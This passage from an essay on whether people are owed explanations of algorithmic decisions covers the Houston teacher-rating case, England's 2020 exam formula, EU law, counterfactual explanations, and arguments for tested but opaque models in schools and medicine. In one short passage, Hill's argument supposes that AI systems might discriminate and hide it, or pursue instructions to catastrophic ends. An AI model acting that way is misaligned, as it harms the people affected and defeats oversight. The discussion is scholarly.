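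Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation, people have no such right. People can sometimes get what they want from an explanation in another way. A pupil who suspects that an examiner added up her marks wrongly needs a re-mark, which she can get without learning the examiner's reasons. If an institution reliably rechecks its decisions on request, it already protects much of people's interest in correcting mistakes. It doesn't protect their interest in planning, because a re-mark doesn't help the pupil work out what to do next time.

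People also need someone to be accountable for the decision being explained. If software puts a child in the wrong maths group, the teacher may not know why, the school only bought the product, and the company that built it has never met the child. An explanation can show how her answers led to the placement, but if the school offers only that, she has nobody to complain to who can defend the placement or undo it.

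### One person's result and the general method

Institutions often answer a demand for reasons by publishing their general method, and sometimes that is enough. Vredenburgh describes an Australian government algorithm that looked for welfare overpayments by averaging each person's yearly income across the year's fortnights. If a fruit picker earned 26,000 dollars in half the year and nothing in the other half, the algorithm would record her as earning 1,000 dollars every fortnight, including those when she had no income and rightly claimed benefits. Once campaigners had made the method public, people with irregular work could see the mistake and correct it without being told how the government had handled their own file.

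That worked because the mistake was in the rule itself, whereas teachers in Houston feared mistakes in how a rule had been applied to them. From 2011 the city's school district rated teachers partly by "value added", a statistical estimate of how much a teacher contributes to students' test scores. A private company, SAS, calculated the estimates. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas described the method in its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017). SAS compared the growth in a teacher's students' scores with the state average for that grade or course, then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of how uncertain it was. A figure between −1 and 1 meant no detectable difference from average, and one below −2 put the teacher in the bottom category.

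Suppose a teacher's students fall 3 points short of average growth, and her score is that shortfall divided by its standard error. With a standard error of 1.6 she scores −1.88 and is rated "below", but with a standard error of 1.4 she scores −2.14 and is rated "well below". The second rating could put her job at risk, because the district used these scores to define ineffectiveness and aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

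The district gave teachers an overview of the method, a guide to reading their reports and a list of the students linked to them. It could not give them the calculation because SAS withheld its software as a trade secret, even from the district. Nobody at the district checked the scores. The district conceded that teachers could not reproduce their own scores, and the teachers' expert also failed to do so, despite having far more access than a teacher would get. Even a known mistake would remain for a time, because correcting one teacher's data meant paying to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which could change everyone else's score.

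The judge, Stephen Smith, relied on an older case about two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests. The controllers had heard how the laboratory worked and had questioned its director, but an appeals court still found the process unfair because the laboratory had destroyed their samples and they could not have them retested. Smith reasoned that a Houston teacher was in the same position and that a general description of the method could not make the process fair. In his view, SAS could keep its trade secrets, but the district could not then fire people based on secret algorithms, and the proper remedy was to overturn the policy.

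The ruling was narrower than its language suggests. Smith decided only that the teachers' claim about fair procedure could go to trial. He dismissed their other claims, including that the scores were an irrational way to judge teachers. The teachers' own expert had agreed that there was good evidence that the scores correlated with effectiveness, if effectiveness meant raising test results. On Smith's reasoning, a measure may be good enough on average for a government to use and still leave a person whose job depends on it without a fair way to check her score.

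The district settled in October 2017. *Good News VAM Is Dead in Houston* (Ravitch, 2017) reproduces the union's announcement, which said the district had agreed not to dismiss teachers based on value-added scores as long as the teachers could not independently test or challenge them. The American Federation of Teachers expected this to end such dismissals in practice, because no contractor was willing or able to meet the court's standard. The teachers won the principle that no one should lose a job over a score that nobody outside the company can check, but they did not win an explanation of their scores. This outcome supports Karlan and Kugelberg's doubts about explanation as much as it supports Vredenburgh's view.

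England's exam grades in 2020 went wrong differently, because there the method was public. The government had cancelled exams during the pandemic. For each subject, schools sent the exam boards the grade they thought each pupil would have achieved and a ranking of the class. In larger classes the boards used only the ranking. They took the grades from a formula, designed by the exams regulator Ofqual, that worked out what share of the class should reach each grade:

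share = C + r(q − p)

- C is the share of the school's earlier pupils who reached the grade in that subject;
- q is the share that national data would predict for this year's class, given its earlier exam results;
- p is the same prediction for the school's earlier classes;
- r is the proportion of the class whose earlier results were available.

A hypothetical class of 25 is at a school where 30% of earlier pupils got an A or better. Predictions from national data are 35% for this year's class and 32% for the earlier pupils, and 80% of the class have earlier results on record. The share of the class given an A or better is then 0.30 + 0.8 × (0.35 − 0.32) = 0.324, or about eight pupils. Leaving aside a later adjustment to national grade boundaries, the top eight in the teacher's ranking would get at least an A and the ninth would get a B. The ninth pupil's own work would affect her grade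 only through the ranking and, slightly, through the earlier results of her class.

Ofqual published a 319-page technical report on the day the A-level results came out. About 39% of the grades were lower than the schools had proposed. The report helped the public debate. For example, critics could see that the smallest classes kept the grades their schools had proposed, which favoured private schools, where small classes are more common. Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* that power over people must be widely known and open to challenge, and the report partly met this standard for the exam system as a whole.

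It did much less for the ninth pupil. She needed to know her rank, how many A grades the formula had given her school, and why her teacher had put her ninth. Schools were not allowed to tell pupils their ranks before results day, and afterwards she could not appeal herself. Her school could appeal on limited grounds, such as wrong data or evidence that its earlier classes were a poor guide to this one, but nobody could use an appeal to reopen the teacher's ranking, and even a perfect explanation would have left her with a B. Vredenburgh argues more generally that an explanation cannot overturn a decision without an appeals process, and that an appeals process is of little use to people who cannot tell whether they should appeal. Four days after the results, following public protest, the government gave every pupil the school's proposed grade unless the formula's was higher. Individual appeals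 had little to do with the change.

### What European law requires

EU law has moved towards giving individuals a right to reasons, though with gaps that matter for schools. The main source is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to face decisions based solely on automated processing that affect them legally or in a similarly significant way, unless a contract requires the decision, the law authorises it or the person has explicitly agreed to it. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must still let the person have a human intervene, put their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

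The phrase "right to an explanation" appears in neither article. It comes from Recital 71, part of the GDPR's non-binding preamble. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo et al., 2025) describes the long academic dispute that followed. Some lawyers held that the regulation gave people only a limited right to be informed, while others held that a right to contest a decision means little to someone who does not know how the organisation reached it.

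The EU Court of Justice largely settled the matter on 27 February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated assessment found her insufficiently creditworthy. When she asked why, the agency gave her information that did not account for the refusal. The Court ruled that Article 15 entitles a person to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the organisation actually applied to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough.

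By that standard, a pupil given Ofqual's technical report would probably not have received an explanation. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people to what extent different personal data would have changed the result. It also ruled that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the person's. The Houston teachers had no such intermediary, and their expert had only the access they got through the lawsuit.

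The GDPR's protection is limited because it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A lender therefore can't avoid the rule just by having an employee sign the form. The protection is less certain where people play a larger part. In 2020 Ofqual argued that its grading involved no automated decision-making because teachers and exam board staff took part. A teacher who reads an essay score and then chooses the grade could make the same argument.

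Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some of these cases. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* (2026), people can demand clear and meaningful explanations when an organisation uses certain high-risk AI systems to make decisions that significantly affect their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain what part the AI system played and the main elements of the decision, even if a person made the final choice. This duty falls on the user of the system, such as a school, not on the company that built it. An opinion piece published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 matters only where the GDPR does not already give a right to an explanation. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanations must be good enough for people to challenge the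 decision.

The right's start date has become confusing. The Austrian Social Ministry told consumers in *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025) that the right would apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act in July 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the requirements for high-risk systems in the listed fields, originally due on 2 August 2026, will now apply from 2 December 2027. Education is one of those fields, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas's *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

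The amended *Article 113* delays the first three sections of the Act's third chapter but not Article 86, which is in the ninth chapter. On paper, the right in Article 86 has therefore applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that makes a system high-risk is in one of the delayed sections, so it is debatable whether anyone can enforce the right before December 2027.

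Even if someone can use the right, two of the duties that would make it useful are also on hold. Companies that build high-risk systems do not yet have to give customers the information they need to interpret the results, and customers do not yet have to tell people that they are using such a system. A school might owe a pupil an explanation but be unable to get it from the supplier, as in Houston, and the pupil might not know to ask. According to Cuatrecasas, a system on the market before the new date is exempt from the requirements unless its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

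These laws probably do nothing for the fractions student. Kieser and colleagues note that the AI Act treats most uses of AI in education as high-risk, and they ask for a finer classification that would exclude low-stakes learning software from that category. But Article 86 applies to a high-risk system only when its decision also affects the person significantly. Being assigned one more exercise does not meet that condition, though spending a year in the wrong maths group might.

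### Nine lawyers and a refused loan

Whether the explanations that software can now produce would satisfy these laws is partly a question for lawyers, so State and colleagues asked some. They invented a bank that uses a model to refuse loans to applicants it rates as high-risk, trained the model on real German credit data, and generated explanations of its refusals. They invited about thirty GDPR experts to complete a questionnaire as if they were the bank's own legal consultants. Nine completed it, and the researchers held six follow-up interviews.

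There were four kinds of explanation. The first was a chart of which features mattered most to the model across all applicants. The second showed how much each feature had raised or lowered the individual applicant's score. The third listed altered versions of the application that the model would have accepted. The fourth gave two rules, one for the refusal and one for a different outcome. Every expert saw the general chart and two of the other kinds, once for an applicant the model had correctly rated high-risk and once for one it had misjudged.

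Most of the experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in legally relevant information. The general chart did worst because it contained nothing about the applicant, and one expert could not see how to use it to argue that she was creditworthy. The altered applications did somewhat better. A small majority thought they would help a customer contest the refusal, but the experts still judged them inadequate for checking whether the refusal was lawful and fair. One thought customers would like learning from them how to improve their chances, but found them no help in assessing the risk of discrimination. State and colleagues could not say that any of the four explanations complied with the GDPR.

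The experts' answers barely changed when the model had misjudged the applicant, and several said they needed to know how the model worked whatever the result. That is reasonable, but an accurate explanation of why the model rated an applicant as high-risk reads much the same whether or not she would have repaid the loan. To show that the model is wrong about her, she needs information the model didn't have.

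The study was small, with nine experts, only four of whom saw the paired rules, and all nine were guessing what an ordinary customer would understand. The charts they saw were in formats familiar to data scientists, and several experts asked for plain text instead, so some of their dissatisfaction may have been with the presentation. State and colleagues also assumed that the bank would volunteer truthful explanations. In the questionnaire, the experts saw little conflict of interest between bank and customer, though in the interviews one of them saw "conflicts in many dimensions".

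### What would have changed the result

The altered loan applications were *counterfactual explanations*, which state what would have had to be different for the outcome to change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed them in 2018 as a way to explain automated decisions without opening the model. The Court of Justice's remark about different personal data leading to a different result suggests a similar approach.

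A college averages a student's attendance and coursework, each out of 100, and passes anyone who scores at least 60. A student with 50 for attendance and 56 for coursework gets 53 and fails. The college can truthfully tell her that she would have passed with 70 for coursework, or with 64 for attendance. This tells her what counts and how far short she fell. If her coursework mark was really 76 and somebody typed 56, the first statement might also prompt her to find the mistake. A college that used a neural network could produce the same kind of statements by feeding it altered records until the result changed, without having to reveal anything about the network's structure.

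But the two statements are only a small part of the full answer. Any pair of marks that adds up to 120 would have earned a pass.

| Attendance | Coursework | Average | What she would have had to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 56 | 53 | (her actual marks) |
| 50 | 70 | 60 | Coursework up 14 |
| 64 | 56 | 60 | Attendance up 14 |
| 57 | 63 | 60 | Both up 7 |

Software usually looks for the closest alternative, but which one is closest depends on how it measures distance. If it adds up the changes, the three passing rows tie at 14 points, but if it measures in a straight line, changing both marks by 7 is closest, at about 9.9. Neither method accounts for effort. Fourteen points of attendance may mean five more weeks of getting up for morning classes, while fourteen points of coursework may mean redoing one essay. For a single parent with a night job, the essay could be harder.

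Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan set out these problems in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020). They point out that a change in a feature is not the same as an action a person can take, and that one action may change several features. If the student came to class more often, her coursework would probably improve too. If it rose by half a point for every point of attendance, she would need about 9 more points of attendance, and the college's figure of 14 would be about 50% too high. The rule may also change before she tries again. If the college raises the pass mark to 65 next year, a student who followed its advice exactly will fail again.

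Some features, such as an applicant's age or the student's attendance last year, cannot be changed. The ninth pupil in the English example could have been told, truthfully, that she would have got an A if her school had done better in the previous three years, but she could not have acted on that. Yet this kind of explanation can be the most valuable one for a person who wants to object. If a lender's model would have accepted an applicant had she been ten years younger, she can take that to a lawyer. Software that hides the features people cannot change, in order to give practical advice, may therefore hide the best grounds for complaint.

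The organisation that made a decision usually chooses which of the many true explanations to give. Suppose the college knows that two of its tutors mark coursework much more harshly than the others. It can truthfully tell the student that she would have passed with better attendance, which sounds like fair criticism of her habits and draws her attention away from the marking. Barocas and colleagues warn that partial explanations give decision-makers this kind of power over the people they judge.

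In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), Bordt, Finck and colleagues extended the argument to cases where the organisation and the person have opposing interests, as they usually do when someone contests a refusal. The organisation can choose among explanation methods, which may disagree with one another, and among each method's settings, until it finds an explanation that suits it. An outsider who sees only the resulting explanation has no agreed standard for judging it wrong. Bordt and colleagues concluded that such explanations cannot serve the purpose transparency law gives them in these disputes.

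The objection is weaker when the person can test the model herself. If the college let the student enter any marks and see the result, she could find all the combinations in the table and see that attendance and coursework count equally. She would still not know why attendance should count for half of her grade, or whether her tutor marked fairly. Vredenburgh thinks people need these reasons to contest a decision, and the college has to supply them because a model's responses to altered data do not contain them.

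### Why organisations prefer opacity

Organisations have respectable arguments for keeping their methods secret. Trade secrets reward investment, and people who know exactly how a score works may cheat it. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, accept that both concerns can be genuine, but argue that they can also hide the decision-maker's own interests. They use a framework from economics, in which a principal relies on an agent to act on her behalf but cannot fully observe what the agent does. They treat lenders, employers and public bodies that make consequential decisions as agents of the public, to varying degrees. An agent who has cut corners, bought a poor product or found that errors save money has a reason to keep the system secret, and may say the secrecy is needed to prevent cheating.

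They also define gaming a system narrowly, as getting a good result that one doesn't merit. Suppose a student learns that her tutor will let her move on from fractions after three right answers, and she practises until she can give them. She has used the information as her school would wish. She would be gaming the tutor if she copied the answers from a friend. Lenders and schools that object to disclosure because people will "adapt" to the rules are often objecting to behaviour they should welcome.

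Cofone and Strandburg propose looking first at a system's mistakes to tell good reasons for secrecy from bad ones. An organisation can disclose these mistakes without revealing its formula. A made-up example from Kieser and colleagues shows how this might work. A school's software predicts which of 1,000 students will fail a physics exam. It flags 80, of whom 30 fail, and it misses 20 others who also fail. The software is right about 93% of the students, yet 50 of the 80 it flags pass.

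If the school gives flagged students extra lessons, the 50 false alarms do little harm. If it removes them from the course to protect its average results, each false alarm harms a student and benefits the school, so the school has little reason to reduce false alarms. Under Cofone and Strandburg's proposal, a lopsided pattern of errors, or a large difference between groups of students, would create a presumption that the school should reveal more unless it could justify itself. The school could reveal different information to students, the public and commercial rivals, since each group wants different information and could do different things with it. The risk that a rival might copy a model is therefore no reason to tell students nothing.

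Cofone and Strandburg make a legal and economic argument, and they do not measure how often organisations use secrecy to protect themselves. The Houston case is at least consistent with their argument. The district said it could not reveal SAS's secrets, but it had also chosen not to audit the scores, and it gave cost as one reason for refusing to recalculate them. Cofone and Strandburg's proposal would have exposed a pattern of bad scores sooner than a lawsuit did, but a teacher still would not have known whether her own score was one of them. Similarly, a student who learns that 50 of the 80 flags were wrong still has to find out whether hers was one of the 50.

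## The view that tested models need not be interpretable

A school could reveal nothing about its early-warning software's reasoning and still defend the 80 flags, if it could show that flagged students who got extra lessons failed less often than similar students who got none. People who hold the third view think such evidence can justify using a model that nobody can understand. They object to a general rule that a model must be interpretable before anyone may use it on people, and most of them want testing instead. Few of them oppose interpretable models themselves.

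### Low stakes and well-studied problems

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argue in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that a system need not be interpretable if its wrong outputs have no serious consequences, or if researchers have studied the problem so well, and tested the system so thoroughly in real use, that people can trust it even though it sometimes errs. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) gives product recommendations, mail sorting by postal code and aircraft collision avoidance as examples of such systems.

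The exemptions depend on how much testing can miss. Doshi-Velez and Kim point out that nobody can list every test a semi-autonomous car should pass, or every hidden factor that might make a credit score discriminatory. If people can follow the model's reasoning, they may notice a problem they did not think to test for. A postal-code reader has few such problems, because the task is narrow and people notice every misdirected letter.

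Even the strongest advocates of interpretable models accept some version of this view. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of the field's open problems, states that not every problem needs an interpretable model. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin focuses mainly on decisions that deeply affect people's lives and on developers who need to find faults in a model.

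The dispute is therefore over which uses count as low-stakes. In education, Kieser and colleagues (2025) classed adaptive learning platforms and automatic feedback as low-stakes, and the scoring of important exams, early-warning systems and university admissions as high-stakes. They want explanations for the high-stakes uses. They want lighter rules for the others because the AI Act's paperwork on risk management, data and oversight could lead schools to give up software that helps students.

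Choosing a single fractions problem for a student is a low-stakes decision. But tutoring software makes thousands of these choices, and a school may later use the mastery estimates behind them to decide who enters the higher maths class. The stakes would then be higher even though the software was the same. Classifying models by how they are used, rather than by type of product, would account for this change, provided that someone at the school noticed it.

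### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Uninterpretable models need a different defence when the stakes are high, and the philosopher Alex John London offered one in 2019, writing about medicine. People commonly expect experts to be able to explain why their advice is right. London thinks this is reasonable for structural engineers, who know enough about loads and materials to explain why a bridge will stand. Doctors often know less about why their treatments work. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century, though its mechanism is still uncertain.

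Plausible explanations have also done harm in medicine. Surgeons long favoured radical mastectomy because, in theory, removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, but a series of trials showed that the theory was false. Researchers hoped that beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A would protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but they had to stop their trial early because the people taking the supplements were getting more cancer and dying more often than those who took none.

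London concludes that where people understand causes poorly, careful testing is a better reason to trust a model than a good explanation is, and calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". A hospital that rejects an accurate but opaque model for a simpler one that misses more disease harms the patients it fails to diagnose.

He wanted regulators to approve each model for a specific task, as they approve a drug for a specific condition. A high score alone would not be enough for hospitals to trust a model. Developers should test it on data from varied settings, then run trials that compare it with current practice and measure results that matter to patients. Hospitals should keep checking it after that. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*. Using the painkiller acetaminophen as their example, they propose that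 experts verify and certify AI systems so that ordinary users can rely on the certificate. They criticize after-the-fact explanations of opaque models, and are willing to prefer a simple, understandable model where one performs adequately.

The best-known case against London is one he discusses himself. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a neural network for predicting deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. The predictions were accurate, because hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care and the extra care saved them. A hospital that used the predictions to decide whom to send home would have sent home the people who most needed to be admitted. Caruana and colleagues chose a less accurate model that they could read and correct.

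London replies that the network correctly answered the question its data could answer, which was who dies given the usual care. The mistake would have been to use it for a different question, but someone has to notice that the question is different. Testing the network on more records from the same hospitals would not have revealed the problem, since those records contain the same pattern. A proper trial probably would have, at some risk to its asthmatic patients. A doctor could have spotted the problem beforehand by reading an interpretable model or, as London points out, by thinking hard about where the data came from, but the interpretable model makes it much harder to overlook.

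Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, describe how a model that learns to recognise cars may rely on the highway in the background. It will then do well on test pictures from the same collection and badly on a car in a field. Similarly, early-warning software might rely on how often students open the online textbook, and test well every year until the school returns to paper copies. A drug can also work differently in a new population, but the pill stays the same, while a school may retrain its model every summer.

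Two further replies concern how people use the advice. *Machine learning in medicine* argues that the methods for appraising drugs do not fully fit models that start to make decisions in place of clinicians. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2024) answers the charge of lethal prejudice by arguing that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate opaque one. As an invented example, suppose that doctors on their own are right about 80 patients in 100, an opaque system about 92 and an interpretable one about 90. If doctors follow the opaque system's advice for half of their patients and the interpretable system's for nine in ten, they will be right about 86 patients in 100 with the opaque system and 89 with the interpretable one. The reply works only if clinicians do behave this way, and it weakens if an explanation makes them accept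 bad advice as readily as good.

*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review of the arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act on their own, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

In education, London's standard would require trials that compare classes using a tutor with classes taught in the usual way. Kieser and colleagues cite some evidence of this kind, a 2016 review by Kulik and Fletcher that found tutoring systems particularly effective. That is a reason to let the fractions student use one, but it does not show that 0.95 is the right threshold or that the software is right about her. She is also less able than a patient to judge from her own case. Someone who takes a painkiller can tell whether the pain has gone, but a student in the lower maths group cannot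 see how she would have done in the higher one.

### Pursuing the aim directly

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can judge whether a technical feature provides it. She also argues that people who ask for interpretability usually want something else, such as a justification for a decision or an assurance that the decision is not discriminatory. Because they treat the lack of interpretability as the problem, when interpretability is only one possible solution, they overlook other solutions.

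Her view is easiest to defend in cases of discrimination. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted how much each patient would cost and used that prediction as a measure of need. The researchers compared its scores with how ill the patients were, and found that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. Knowing how the algorithm predicted costs would not have revealed this, because a clear and accurate formula for costs can still be a bad guide to need. A school could check its early-warning software in the same way, by comparing false alarms among boys and girls, or among native and second-language speakers.

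Krishnan also separates the cause of an output from its justification. Andrea Pedeferri's (2021) summary of the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute quotes Krishnan's comparison with a person who explains their answer by describing how their neurons are firing. Similarly, a printout of every multiplication in a deep knowledge tracing network would show the girl the whole cause of her extra problem but not the justification for it.

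This objection is strong against neural networks but weaker against simple models. In Bayesian knowledge tracing, what causes an estimate is largely also what justifies it. The student's mistake lowered the estimate of her skill a great deal because students who have the skill rarely make such mistakes, which is also why it should. If she disagrees with that reason, for example because she often mistypes, she is disagreeing with what the software actually did.

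Krishnan's substitution also fails for some aims. A school that wants fairness between groups can measure it. But if Conati and colleagues are right that the reason for a judgement is sometimes part of the lesson, no audit can make up for a student not getting that reason. An audit also can't replace the reason for a student who wants to know what to practise. Krishnan does not claim to have made a decisive case for giving up the concept, and Pedeferri, who agrees that the field needs clearer terms, still thinks that people have a right to understand how others assess them. Krishnan's argument works best as a demand that anyone who calls for interpretability name the purpose, since only some purposes will turn out to need it.

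### Eighty flags and one error rate

Kieser and colleagues' hypothetical early-warning system shows both what testing can do for a person and its limits. The system flags 80 of 1,000 students, and 30 of those 80 fail. Its 93% accuracy is almost no reason to use it, because only 50 of the 1,000 students fail, so software that flagged nobody would be 95% accurate.

The same test gives more informative figures. The software catches 60% of the students who fail, which Kieser and colleagues consider insufficient and unethical in practice, since the missed students get no warning. Of the students it flags, 37.5% fail. Only 5% of all students fail, so a flagged student is seven and a half times as likely to fail as the average student. But she is still more likely to pass than to fail, and a teacher who has heard only "93% accurate" will probably assume the reverse.

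A school could correct that assumption without explaining the model's reasoning, by printing on every notice that five out of eight students who receive it go on to pass. The 50 wrongly flagged students, their parents and their teachers would then have a fair idea of how seriously to take the flag. For someone deciding how much to worry, the error rate may well be more useful than a list of the factors behind the flag.

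The school could also give each student an individual probability of failing. Kieser and colleagues stress that a teacher deciding whether to send one student to summer school needs to know how uncertain the prediction about that student is, which the average of 37.5% does not show. Suppose the software gives 40 of the flagged students a 60% chance of failing and the other 40 a 15% chance. If these probabilities are accurate, about 24 students in the first group and 6 in the second will fail, for the same total of 30. The school can check them after the exam by counting the failures in each group, again without knowing how the software calculated the probabilities.

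Even with a figure of her own, a girl cannot know whether her flag is one of the wrong ones. If the software raised her figure because of homework she missed while in hospital, she and her teacher could see that it is probably too high for her, but only if they knew that missed homework had counted. If the school shows her only the records it fed into the software, she can find a wrong entry but not a true entry that the software has misread. Published error rates keep the 80 students as a group from taking the flag too seriously, but they do not give any one student the means to get her flag removed.

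### Whether people meet the same standard

The reasoning of the teacher who would otherwise have written the list of struggling students is also hard to see. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics hold software to a standard that human decision-makers do not meet. A loan officer may form a view within seconds from an applicant's clothes. A judge may settle on a fair outcome and then search for a precedent to support it, and higher courts rarely overturn a trial judge's impression of whether a witness was honest. People also sincerely give reasons that were not their real ones. In an experiment by Petter Johansson and colleagues, participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter then secretly handed them the other picture. Most did not notice, and explained why they had chosen the face they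 had actually rejected.

Zerilli and colleagues support a right to explanation, but argue about what form it should take. They use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining behaviour by what a thing is made of, how it is designed to work, or what it believes and wants. If Mary stays home on Saturday, we normally explain it by saying that she is saving for a house, not by describing her brain cells. They argue that software that makes similar decisions should be explained with similar reasons, such as which factors counted most or what would have changed the result. They therefore object to proposals like that of a House of Lords committee, which in 2018 called it unacceptable to deploy AI with a substantial effect on someone's life unless it could explain its decisions fully. Such a rule could keep better software out of the fields that would gain most from it, while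 people there go on deciding by hunch.

Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, accepts that people often misreport their reasons, but thinks that someone who gives a reason tends to hold herself to it afterwards. If a teacher tells a student that she marked an essay down for its lack of sources, she commits herself to treating the next essay the same way, and the student can remind her of it. An explanation that a second program attaches to a model's output does not influence the model's later outputs in this way. Peters claims only that this sometimes makes people more transparent than models. A school could partly make up for the difference by testing whether models behave as their explanations imply and withdrawing those that fail.

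Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, replies that human minds, though opaque, evolved slowly and resemble one another, so people know roughly how others go wrong. AI systems change quickly and differ in their data and goals, and may find new ways to discriminate and to hide it. Hill also raises the fear that a powerful AI could pursue its instructions to a catastrophic end, which no human judge would do. The milder worry about unfamiliar bias is enough to apply the argument to schools, where teachers know to watch for a colleague who favours neat handwriting but nobody knows in advance what an essay-scoring network may have learned to reward.

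Familiar errors can still be serious, though. Software has the advantage that a school can run the same essay through a scoring model a hundred times with small changes to see what changes the mark, which it could never do with a teacher. Hill's argument therefore supports unusually thorough testing at least as well as it supports interpretable models. Zerilli later accepted that everyday reasons are not always enough. In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, he argues that they will often be enough to judge whether an automated decision is justified, and devotes a section to cases that need a deeper explanation.

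The comparison with people also depends on the software being at least as good as they are, a point Emma Young raised in the British Psychological Society's *Research Digest*. Psychologists had warned against imposing stricter transparency requirements on algorithms that are more accurate than people. Young thought clear evidence of that greater accuracy in hiring, healthcare and punishment would do more to win over a sceptical public.

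### Cost, secrecy and gaming

Some objections to a general requirement for interpretability are practical. Building an interpretable model takes skilled work, and the survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* concedes that it slows a project down, because developers who can see how the model works invariably discover faults in the data. It adds that fixing those faults produces a better model, so part of the extra time goes to finding errors that an opaque model would have kept. Kieser and colleagues are willing to choose a slightly less accurate system if its results are easier to explain, though it is disputed whether interpretable models are less accurate.

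Companies also say they cannot reveal valuable methods. This defense is weaker for a supplier like the one in Houston, whose scores could get a teacher fired, than for a company that recommends films. In tutoring, at least, a company can compete without a secret formula, since Corbett and Anderson published theirs in 1994 and the exercises and hints around it are still worth paying for.

The worry that people will game a rule they know is harder to dismiss. Once students know that an essay scorer rewards length, some will pad their essays, and the score will be a worse measure of their writing. Kieser and colleagues quote Goodhart's law, that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure. Experiments are needed to find out how often people game a rule once they learn it. But a scorer that padding can fool was already giving undeserved marks to students who happened to write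 at length, and secrecy only hid this. The objection is stronger when a rule uses a sign that is accurate but easy to fake. If early-warning software flags students who stop opening their coursework, a student who wants to escape attention could leave the page open all night, and she might be the one who most needs help.

### Where the three views part

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much weight a student's claim to her own data deserves, and no experiment will settle that. Much of the rest depends on three factual questions.

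One open question is whether people want the reasoning. Kay and Vredenburgh can answer that a right is worth having even if few people use it. But if most students would only glance at an explanation, it is hard to justify making every school pay for one, and Kieser and colleagues' case for lighter rules is stronger. If people ask mainly when a result is bad or surprising, a school might owe them reasons on request.

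Another question is whether seeing a model's reasoning helps people. Conati and colleagues' argument from teaching holds only if students who see the model learn more, or at least judge their own knowledge better. The argument that people need reasons to contest decisions holds only if people given reasons catch more mistakes than people given only an error rate and a right to a re-mark. London's case is stronger if explanations mainly make people more confident, whether or not the model is right.

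The last question is whether the explanation people get is true. Bayesian knowledge tracing can show the girl the actual steps that produced her 37%. With an opaque model, someone has to construct the explanation afterwards, and it may describe a process that never took place. A student who trusts a false explanation may spend a month practising the wrong skill, a mistake that a notice giving only the error rate would not have led her to make.

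## When people ask for the reasoning

People don't ask about most outcomes. A student has more reason to wonder how the software worked out her grade when it is lower than she expected. If that is the usual pattern, the demand for explanations depends more on the outcome a person has just received than on the model, and a school could learn little about that demand by asking pupils whether they approve of transparency.

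### A lower grade than expected

The best-known experiment on this in education grew out of a dispute over grades in a university class. Several teaching assistants had marked the homework, some more harshly than others, and the students with harsh markers complained. The instructor calmed the students by promising to correct the grades statistically, but they were upset again when the instructor announced both the original and the corrected grades.

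Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, recreated the situation in an online course. Learners wrote an essay, graded it themselves and then received grades from several classmates. Software combined the classmates' grades, allowing for markers who were harsh, lenient or unreliable. Of the 120 learners who took part, 17 had not graded their own essay or had submitted it too late, which left 103. Kizilcec had randomly assigned each of them to one of three versions of the page that announced the grade:

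- 39 learners saw one sentence, which gave the grade as the one their peers had awarded and left out the adjustment;
- 34 learners read a general account of the procedure, including the name of the statistical method and the fact that it corrected for easy and harsh graders;
- 30 learners read the same account and also saw each classmate's raw grade and how the software had adjusted it.

On the same page, they rated how well they understood the grading, how fair and accurate it was, and how much they trusted their peers to grade fairly. Kizilcec averaged the answers into a trust score from 0 to 6, and counted learners as having done worse than expected if the grade they gave themselves was more than two points above the one they received.

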